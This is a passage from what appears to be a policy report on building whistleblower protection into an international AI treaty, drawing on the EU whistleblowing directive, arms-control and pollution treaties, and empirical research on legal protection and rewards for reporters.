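| A report may concern conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule | Several states left this out | No protection for reporting that a company split one run in two to stay below a threshold |
| A worker may go straight to an authority | Several states require an internal report first, or allow direct reports only in special circumstances | The engineer has to alert managers who could delete the logs |
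| A worker is not liable for breaking an NDA if the disclosure was reasonably thought necessary | Several states add conditions, such as good faith | The company can attack the engineer's motives |
| The employer must prove that its action had nothing to do with the report | Several states make the worker produce evidence of retaliation first or prove that the report was lawful; one applies the rule for only two years | The engineer needs evidence that the company holds |
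| States must balance enforcement against national security | About half of national laws have faults here; some exclude all classified information, and a few exclude defence or intelligence staff | No protection on a project that the government has classified |

Several states had also failed to cover EU laws added to the directive's list after 2019. A state that copied the original list and never updated it could leave out the AI Act. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring protection for reports about the treaty's rules "as amended".

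The Commission has not used its powers against these defects as it did against delay. In April 2026, the Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* found that no member state's law fully complied and that the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the laws' content. The Court's procedure partly explains the difference. If a state has not notified the Commission of any law, the Court can fine it in its first judgment. If a state has passed a defective law, the Commission normally has to win one case and then, if the state does not comply with the judgment, bring a second case to get a fine.

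Financial pressure has sometimes led countries to change their laws when court action was slow. In *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, Nowers (2026) lists Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania as having already amended their laws. Several of these changes followed from Commission feedback or conditions on EU recovery funds, and Nowers and Terracol write that the Commission reportedly withheld funds from Slovakia and Romania.

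### Which parts of the directive states copied

Nowers also summarises a study in which the Government Accountability Project and the Whistleblowing International Network scored all 27 national laws against 20 best-practice standards. The scores ranged from 10 to 18 and averaged 14.2. The directive had scored about 16 in an earlier assessment, so the typical national law was somewhat weaker than the directive, though at least one was stronger.

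The laws scored best where the directive is explicit. Compliance was 94.4% on who is protected, 90.7% on the ban on retaliation, and 88.9% on the ban on contracts that silence workers. The laws did much worse on remedies, with half falling short on full compensation and 44.4% falling short on interim relief. The directive mentions both but leaves the details to national law. The lowest score, 14.8%, was for protecting duty speech, the reports that people make as part of their job, which the directive does not expressly require.

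Both organisations campaign for stronger laws, and they chose standards that go beyond what the directive requires. Even so, the pattern is a good reason to make an AI treaty detailed, particularly on remedies. If the treaty said only that compensation must be "full", many states would probably interpret that as covering lost salary but not unvested shares.

Detailed laws also have to be applied. *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol 2026) found that penalties ranged from €15 to €1 million and that authorities seldom imposed them, according to Nowers's summary. It also found that many laws repeat the directive's words on the burden of proof without moving the burden to employers. The VoiceGuard project interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals who support them in six countries. Respondents in Luxembourg were much happier with how organisations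 had handled their reports than respondents elsewhere, although Luxembourg was one of the states the Court fined for passing their laws late. This difference may be chance, given so few interviews, but passing a law on time is clearly different from applying it well.

The Commission has not finished its own evaluation, which could lead to amendments. It consulted the public from January to April 2026. *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission, reports that experts from the 27 states discussed a study's preliminary findings in Brussels on 27 November. Nowers and Terracol fear that businesses will use the evaluation to press for weaker rules, such as an exemption for companies with fewer than 250 workers from the duty to open an internal channel. *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, from the EESC, an EU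 advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, calls for systematic data on what happens after people report, which is needed to judge how well the 27 laws work.

### A minimum that does not pull down stronger laws

A government with a generous whistleblower law could use a common standard as a reason to cut protections to the minimum. Article 25 of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) forbids member states from using the directive to justify such cuts in the areas it covers.

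This does not stop a later government from reducing a generous protection to the EU minimum for reasons unrelated to the directive, but that government could not claim that the EU required the reduction.

States that go further than the directive requires must preserve the rights of people accused in reports and the penalties for knowingly false reports. The Commission found that a large majority of states had extended protection to subjects the directive does not cover, such as corruption or serious breaches of purely national law. This weakens the objection that states will do no more than a minimum standard requires.

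An AI treaty would need a rule like Article 25 because Congress could implement the treaty with a statute that protected only reports of treaty violations and overrode broader state laws such as New York's. Some New York employees would then lose protection because the United States had joined the treaty. The rule would make that loss of protection a breach of the treaty.

### The model nuclear treaty

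Arms control is closer to AI than corruption is, but it offers very little law to test. The most ambitious whistleblower clause belongs to the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty to abolish nuclear weapons that lawyers, scientists and doctors wrote in 1997 and revised in 2007. The revised text, annexed to the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives* (2008), would require states to pass laws giving "all necessary protection" to people who report violations. Article VII then sets out what this means:

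- Everyone must report violations to a new international agency, and this duty overrides national security laws and employment contracts.
- No state may arrest, prosecute or try a person for giving the agency or a national authority information about a suspected violation.
- An employer may not discriminate against a worker or job applicant for reporting, or for opposing a practice as a suspected violation.
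- A person whom a national court or authority rules against because of a report to the agency may appeal to the agency, whose decision is final.
- Informants in danger have a right to asylum in every other member state.

This comes close to what Rotblat wanted, and in one respect it is stronger than Article X of the superintelligence draft, because an engineer convicted of leaking secrets to the treaty body could ask that body to overturn the conviction. Few governments would let an international agency overrule their courts in a national security case. The drafters put square brackets, which marked disputed text, around the words "in good faith" and around a clause allowing cash rewards.

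The convention never became a treaty, and its drafters had not expected it to in that form. Weiss, who helped write the original version, explains in *Taking the Law Seriously* (2011) that it was meant to show that such a treaty was feasible. Costa Rica circulated the original at the UN in 1997 and submitted the revision, *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2007), to a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 2010, 133 states voted for a UN resolution calling for immediate negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention, with 28 against and 23 abstaining. But the draft could take effect only once every state with nuclear weapons had ratified it, and the United States and other nuclear powers opposed any timetable for giving up their weapons.

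The failure is therefore weak evidence of how states view whistleblower protection, since states that reject disarmament have no need to object to Article VII in particular. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is stronger evidence. The 122 states that adopted it in 2017 had no nuclear weapons to conceal, yet they did not include protection for informants.

Weiss also wrote that the draft "may be going too far" in requiring every state to pass implementing laws, because in some countries a treaty becomes national law automatically. That objection is fair for a ban on weapons but weaker for whistleblower protection, because a dismissed employee needs a court, a deadline and a rule on damages, which treaties seldom supply.

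### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires states to apply its prohibitions to people and companies through criminal law, but it does not require them to protect anyone who reports a violation. The model legislation that the convention's organisation offers governments focuses on offences, declarations and inspections. The lack of protection was already a problem in 1992, before the convention opened for signature, when Russia arrested the chemist Vil Mirzayanov for disclosing state secrets. He had revealed that the country had secretly developed a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994, after protests abroad.

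The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has no whistleblower clause either. The *Guide to CTBT National Implementation Measures* (2025), published by the CTBTO, the body preparing to enforce the treaty, mentions whistleblower protection in one sentence, which says states "may" consider it to help prevent nuclear explosions. The sentence refers to witness protection and immunity from prosecution, not job security. The guide sends drafters to its model laws for wording, but the provisions it cites have no wording on whistleblowers.

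These treaties rely mainly on instruments and inspectors. Seismic stations can detect most nuclear explosions without an insider's help, but nothing comparable exists for a training run. The treaties' lack of whistleblower provisions is therefore weak evidence that an AI treaty could do without whistleblowers, though it does mean that negotiators would have no arms control precedent in force to copy.

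### A state that went further than its treaty

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires states to punish violations severely enough to discourage them, but does not mention rewards for informants. The United States added rewards through the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, passed in 1980, which lets a court give up to half of a criminal fine to the people whose information led to the conviction.

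Prosecutors can use the law even when the ship is foreign and the pollution happened far from America. Large ships must keep a record of how they dispose of oily waste. A crew that dumps the waste at sea usually falsifies the record, and when the ship carries that record into an American port, prosecutors can charge the company over it. Leaving a training run out of a declaration would be a similar offence.

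In 2013 an engineer on the *Caribbean Princess*, a cruise ship registered in Bermuda, found that the crew had used a hidden pipe to dump oily waste off the English coast. The engineer left the ship at Southampton and told the British authorities, who passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard. Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty and paid a $40 million penalty, and in 2017 a court in Florida awarded the engineer $1 million.

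MARPOL did not have to require the reward, because one state with important ports could offer it and reach ships from all over the world. A country with a large market for AI could try something similar by requiring every developer that sells there to file accurate declarations, wherever it trains its models. The country would have less power over a company or government that trained a model in secret and never offered it for sale.

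### What an AI treaty would lack

The EU had several ways to make governments act that an AI treaty probably would not have. The Commission reads every national law and can sue a government without another government's permission. The EU's Court of Justice has compulsory jurisdiction over all 27 members, while neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The EU can also collect its fines. When Poland refused to pay penalties in a dispute over a coal mine, the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

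Some workers can also rely on EU law directly. Once the deadline for putting a directive into national law has passed, a person can invoke its clear and unconditional provisions in a national court against the state, but not against a private employer. An engineer at a public research institute might therefore have had a claim before the national law existed, while one at a private AI company would have had to sue the government for its delay.

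Even with all this, only three of 27 closely allied governments met the deadline. An AI treaty would require more of rival governments, with less power to enforce it. General treaty law forbids states from citing domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty, as the CTBTO notes, but that rule is of little use without a court to apply it. A fine on the scale of Germany's also would not deter a government that thought its AI programme vital to national security.

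Access to AI chips could give states some of the incentive that EU funds provide. A treaty could limit the superintelligence draft's default approval of chip sales to states that had submitted a whistleblower law and received a favourable report on it from independent experts. Because the review would come before the approval, nobody would have to sue. This condition could influence states that import most of their chips, but not the United States, whose companies design the leading ones. It would have less effect on China as the Chinese chip industry grew.

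Those two governments would have to put pressure on each other. Each could refuse to bring its main obligations into force until the other had passed its whistleblower law. This would be a reasonable response to a missing statute, but it would work less well against a subtle defect, such as a court interpreting a burden-of-proof rule in a way that left it without effect. Neither government would be likely to suspend a treaty on superintelligence over that, so they would have to settle such points in the text before either ratified it.

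## Whether legal protection brings more reports of real violations

Supporters of a treaty clause expect legal protection to reveal violations that would otherwise stay hidden, while some opponents expect it to encourage weak complaints. Researchers have tested both expectations, mostly in other industries, by studying past cases, running experiments and comparing places where the law or the cost of losing a job changed.

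### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker took a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The study gives a range when some cases were unclear. For example, 13 of the 30 people feared retaliation, five did not, and the evidence on the other 12 was unclear, so the share who feared retaliation is between 43% and 83%.

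Employers retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers and unjustly dismissed 20–30%. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57%, though it helped the careers of 17–30%. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge.

These figures cannot show how many more people would report if the law protected them, because everyone in the sample did report. Suppose 1,000 employees see wrongdoing and 30 report it, 13 of them despite being afraid. Fear might have silenced 900 of the other 970, and legal protection could then lead many of them to report. Or fear might have silenced only 20, while the rest stayed quiet because they didn't care or thought nobody would act. The sample of 30 would be the same in both cases. Beri and Baker also collected information on colleagues who stayed silent, but found it too sparse to publish.

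Famous cases probably exaggerate retaliation too, since a dramatic dismissal makes a better news story. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) cites older research that found retaliation rates of between 6% and 38%. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied employees who sued companies for defrauding the US government, and only 21% of those cases involved no retaliation. That figure relies on the employees' own accounts in their lawsuits, and people whose employers treated them well may be less likely to sue. An engineer at an AI company could not work out the risk of retaliation for reporting from these numbers.

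### An experiment on protection

A laboratory experiment can compare how similar people behave with and without protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues recruited 600 people in Hamburg, nearly all of them students, to play a game in groups of four for small sums of money. The employer could break a rule to gain points at the expense of a third player. The employee saw whether the employer had broken the rule and could report a violation either way. A prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and had to pay to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee, unless the employee had protection. A random half of the employees were unproductive, which gave the employer a reason to dismiss them regardless of whether they had reported anything.

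The main comparison was between three rules. Under the first, nobody was protected. Under the second, anyone who made a report was protected, which was meant to resemble laws that require only a reasonable belief. Under the third, employees were protected only if an investigation confirmed their report. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, calls protection under the second rule "belief-based" and protection under the third "fact-based".

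| How often it happened | No protection | Any report protected | Only confirmed reports protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees reported a real violation | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees reported a real violation | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees made a false report when there was no violation | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Unproductive employees made a false report when there was no violation | 23% | 81% | 19% |
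| Prosecutors investigated after a report | 93% | 65% | 79% |

Both kinds of protection led to more true reports. But when any report brought protection, most unproductive employees reported innocent employers to save their own jobs. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%, prosecutors investigated fewer of them, and employers broke the rule about as often as before.

Multiplying the table's reporting and investigation rates gives the chance that an employee reported a violation and the prosecutor then investigated. For unproductive employees, this was 71% (0.76 × 0.93) with no protection and 63% (0.97 × 0.65) under the looser rule, where any report brought protection. For productive employees, it fell from 60% to 58%. The looser rule therefore produced more true reports but slightly fewer investigations of real violations. Under the stricter rule, the chance was 73% for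 unproductive employees and 63% for productive ones, slightly higher than with no protection.

The stricter rule would be hard to use, and Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend it as policy. A real investigation can take years, and the employee needs a salary in the meantime. Investigators also make mistakes. In another version of the game, investigations missed 30% of real violations, and employers with unproductive staff broke the rule 32% of the time instead of 20%. An engineer who correctly reported a missing training run would lose protection if the AI company deleted the logs before inspectors arrived.

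The experiment probably exaggerates the problem of false reports under a reasonable-belief law. In the game, a false report carried no penalty and looked exactly like a true one. Unproductive employees without protection almost always lost their jobs, so they had little to lose by lying. SB 53 and the EU directive do not protect people who knowingly make false reports, and an engineer who reports a missing run would normally have to point to some evidence. But as in the game, someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work would be tempted to make a false report.

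### How more reports can find fewer violations

Suppose an AI authority oversees companies with 1,000 employees in total. Of these, 100 each know about a different real violation and 900 know of none. The authority can investigate 30 reports a year. Before legal protection, 20% of the employees who know of a violation and 1% of the others make a report. Protection raises these rates to 40% and 4%.

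| | Before protection | After protection |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 20 | 40 |
| Unfounded reports | 9 | 36 |
| Share of reports that are true | 69% | 53% |
| Violations found with 30 investigations | 20 | About 16 |

The number of true reports doubles, but the authority finds fewer violations because it can investigate only 30 of the 76 reports and can't tell beforehand which are true. With enough staff to investigate all 76, it would find 40 violations. A quick first check would also help. For instance, comparing each report with the company's electricity use might eliminate three quarters of the unfounded reports. That would leave 49 reports, 82% of them true, and 30 investigations would find about 24 violations.

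A treaty that requires protection should therefore also require enough investigators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the agency has only 30 to 50 staff to sort through its tips. They also argue that unfounded reports do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely succeed. If such reports often succeeded, companies might expect to be fined even when they obeyed the law, which would give them less reason to obey it.

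Investigating every report can also discourage reporting. In a theoretical model that Mechtenberg and colleagues summarise, an authority that investigates only when someone reports reveals to the employer that there was a report. The employer then retaliates, and employees stop reporting. The authority does better if its investigations depend less on reports, which is a reason to carry out routine inspections as well.

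### Evidence from real workplaces

Most of the evidence from real workplaces concerns physical safety in the United States. After large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020). Violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

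This is good evidence that people report more when retaliation would cost them less, but it does not show that banning retaliation lowers that cost as much as higher unemployment benefits do. Those benefits would also replace very little of an AI engineer's pay, so a law protecting AI employees would have to do more to have a similar effect.

*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) tested the effect of legal protection itself. In 1970 only California's courts recognised an exception to at-will employment for workers who followed public policy or refused to violate it. By 1990 courts in 42 states did, and the exception had grown to cover whistleblowing and injury compensation claims. The timing in each state depended largely on when a suitable case reached a judge, so it probably had little to do with safety trends.

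In a 2024 study in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, Johnson and colleagues compared workplace injury rates before and after state courts adopted the exception with rates in other states. The main measure was how often a federal inspection followed a death or an accident that hospitalized at least three workers. Injuries fell by 11–13% where courts adopted the exception.

Laws passed by state legislatures had less effect than the court-made rule. Whistleblower statutes reduced injuries by about 8% in the simplest comparison, but this result was not statistically significant in one of the stricter comparisons. Laws protecting workers who claimed compensation had no detectable effect. The court-made rule let dismissed workers seek punitive damages, but most of the statutes did not. Statutes with larger penalties reduced injuries more. A treaty that banned retaliation without specifying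 penalties might therefore achieve little.

Injuries are only an indirect measure of reporting. The court-made rule protected compensation claims as well as whistleblowing, and either protection could have made employers more careful. Workers also notice a dangerous machine more easily than most AI employees would notice an undeclared training run. But injuries can show deterrence that a count of reports would miss. If companies break the law less often, people have less to report, so the number of reports could stay the same even though the law is working.

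A newer study, *Does Whistleblowing Protection Save Lives?* (Yeboah, Gerged and colleagues, 2026), uses 18,303 yearly observations of firms in 60 countries from 2003 to 2023. Stronger whistleblower protection was associated with injury rates about 23% below the average. The relationship was stronger where public institutions were better and weaker in cultures that defer more to authority. Firms or countries that protect whistleblowers may also take safety more seriously in other ways. The study uses several statistical methods to account for this, but they rule it out less convincingly than a comparison based on chance differences in when courts ruled. If the differences between countries also hold for AI, the same treaty clause would produce fewer reports in some member states than in others.

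### Do employees know where to report?

Protection can't influence people who don't know about it. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) studied 554 press releases in which the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, named companies that had broken its rules. OSHA issued a release only if the penalty exceeded a set amount, so the study could compare counties where a company's penalty was above that amount with counties in the same state where it was below.

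After a press release, tips about other workplaces in the same industry and county rose by about 15%. That is less than one extra tip per release, or about 400 in total. Inspections prompted by tips rose by 14%, and inspectors found more violations. But the increase in tips lasted only about six months and came mainly after releases that mentioned the whistleblower programme. Tips did not rise significantly when no news outlet covered the release.

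The increase was also concentrated in states with strong trade unions, which can help members who face retaliation. Johnson and colleagues found that legal protection reduced injuries much more at unionised employers. Strongly unionised states differ from others in many ways, so this does not prove that unions were the cause. Still, both studies suggest that publicity and legal rights work better when employees have an organisation to turn to. Few AI engineers belong to a union, so a treaty might need to provide some of that support in other ways, such as free legal advice. Beri and Baker recommend an advice service to help people decide whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

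New York's public appeal to AI workers in September 2026 resembles OSHA's press releases. If AI workers respond the same way, the state will have to repeat the appeal and publicise cases where it acted on a report.

### Fear or futility?

Researchers disagree about whether fear of retaliation is the main reason people stay silent. Heese and Leonelli say it usually is, whereas Ganz and Koch say the main reason is the belief that no one will act. Beri and Baker's cases can't settle the question, because the belief that a report would achieve nothing discouraged 40–83% of the whistleblowers, almost the same range as fear of retaliation.

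Some employees may both doubt that regulators will act and expect their company to identify them. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey of almost 4,000 employees in which about half thought regulators were unwilling or unable to take action against companies, and 59% thought their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. Employees who believe both have two reasons to stay silent, and a ban on retaliation addresses only their fear of being identified.

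Experiments also suggest that enforcement matters. In *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), participants were willing to report, and misconduct fell sharply, when punishment for misconduct was severe and certain. Every EU state now has a whistleblower law, but the EESC finds that fear of retaliation and slow procedures still undermine confidence in reporting.

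Figures on how many people use companies' own channels are harder to interpret. NAVEX, a company that sells compliance software, finds a median of 0.85 reports per 100 employees in continental Europe and 1.86 in North America. But its figures come from organisations that chose to use its services, and cultures differ in how readily people complain, so the gap does not show that the directive has failed. A high rate of reporting does not prove that protection works, either. Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective" because they uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, against 16.5% for internal audits. That comparison shows at most how useful tips are, because some of the people who gave them would have reported without legal protection, and the figure doesn't show how many.

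### Protection or money

A government could also pay people to report. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a survey of law and research in Europe and the United States, finds that in economic theory rewards should give people a stronger incentive to expose misconduct, but could also have side effects. The main concerns are that money attracts false claims and displaces the moral motives of people who would have reported without it.

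Dey and colleagues tested the first concern using more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act. This US law lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered. Appeals court decisions raised the likely reward in some regions but not others. Larger rewards led to 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent longer investigating, and the share of cases that ended in a settlement rose by about 3%. The share of people who raised the problem inside the company first did not fall.

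An earlier paper by the same researchers, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), found that only 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, which raised the concern that many had no merit. This is compatible with the later finding, because many lawsuits may be weak even though the extra ones that larger rewards attracted do not seem to have been weaker than the rest.

Rewards can also compensate whistleblowers for their losses. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers' income fell by up to $6,500 a year, while the expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for 21 years. However, the estimate used the median income in each whistleblower's neighbourhood, not their actual income. Someone who lost a good job but kept the same house would appear to have lost nothing, so the true loss may have been larger.

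An AI employee could lose far more by reporting a violation than a reward would pay. If rewards were 10–30% of the fine, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the maximum penalty of $1 million under California's SB 53 would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. Even a $5 million fine would produce at most $1.5 million, less than the equity Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. Rewards would therefore do little to encourage senior AI staff to report violations unless the treaty also set much higher fines than California does.

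The evidence conflicts on whether rewards weaken people's moral motives for reporting. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested the effects of money and social approval in a laboratory experiment. According to the working-paper version, rewards made people significantly more likely to report and did not substantially weaken the motives that came from expecting others to judge them. But in another experiment, reported in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, a reward programme sometimes led to less reporting than offering no reward.

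Some of the disagreement may come from differences in whom the report would harm. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work, and offered some of them money for reporting an absence. Rewards could backfire because people dislike being paid to harm others. An engineer might dislike being rewarded for exposing a teammate, but mind less if the reward were for exposing a company. Someone reporting a secret government project to a treaty body might feel this dislike most strongly, which supports the superintelligence draft's choice to leave rewards out.

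Many existing reward programmes also protect employees from retaliation, so their success does not show that money works better than protection. Research by Heemin Lee, described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, found that reward programmes can help deter fraud. One programme Lee studied, run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, combines rewards with stronger protection from retaliation. The commission made awards to only 47 people in the 2024 financial year. The other tips were not necessarily false, since an award requires a successful case with large penalties and may come years after the tip. An employee who has just lost a salary can't rely on an award for living expenses, because it may never arrive.

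### What SB 53 could show

California's SB 53 offers a chance to study legal protection inside AI companies, but the official figures will be hard to interpret. The Attorney General's yearly summaries, due to begin in 2027, will cover employees who reported and not those who stayed silent. If there are few reports, companies may be obeying the law, or staff may be afraid, unaware of the channel or unsure whether SB 53 covers them. Lawsuits have the same limitation, because an employee who never reports can't sue for retaliation.

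The act's narrow scope might help researchers measure its effect. They could ask covered employees and their colleagues whether they would report the same danger, and compare the answers with those of similar staff in another state. If the act works, covered employees in California should be more willing to report dangers that break no law. The difference should be smaller for an illegal omission from a declaration, because the general law protects both covered employees and their colleagues.

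A survey of this kind would be useful only if it also reached people with no complaint. If an advocacy group recruited volunteers through its website, people who had already clashed with their employer would be most likely to respond. A random sample from company staff lists would be better, but employees might not answer honestly if the company ran the survey. An outside organisation could collect the answers and publish only the totals and the response rate.

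Treaty members could make later evaluations easier by publishing the same figures. Ganz and Koch recommend that authorities regularly publish how many reports they receive, what happened to them and how long they took. To show whether protection brings more reports of real violations, members would also need to count how many reports an investigation confirmed and how many violations inspectors found without a report. If reports rose but the number confirmed did not, the authority would be either receiving more unfounded reports or failing to investigate valid ones. Rechecking a random sample of dismissed reports would help it tell which.
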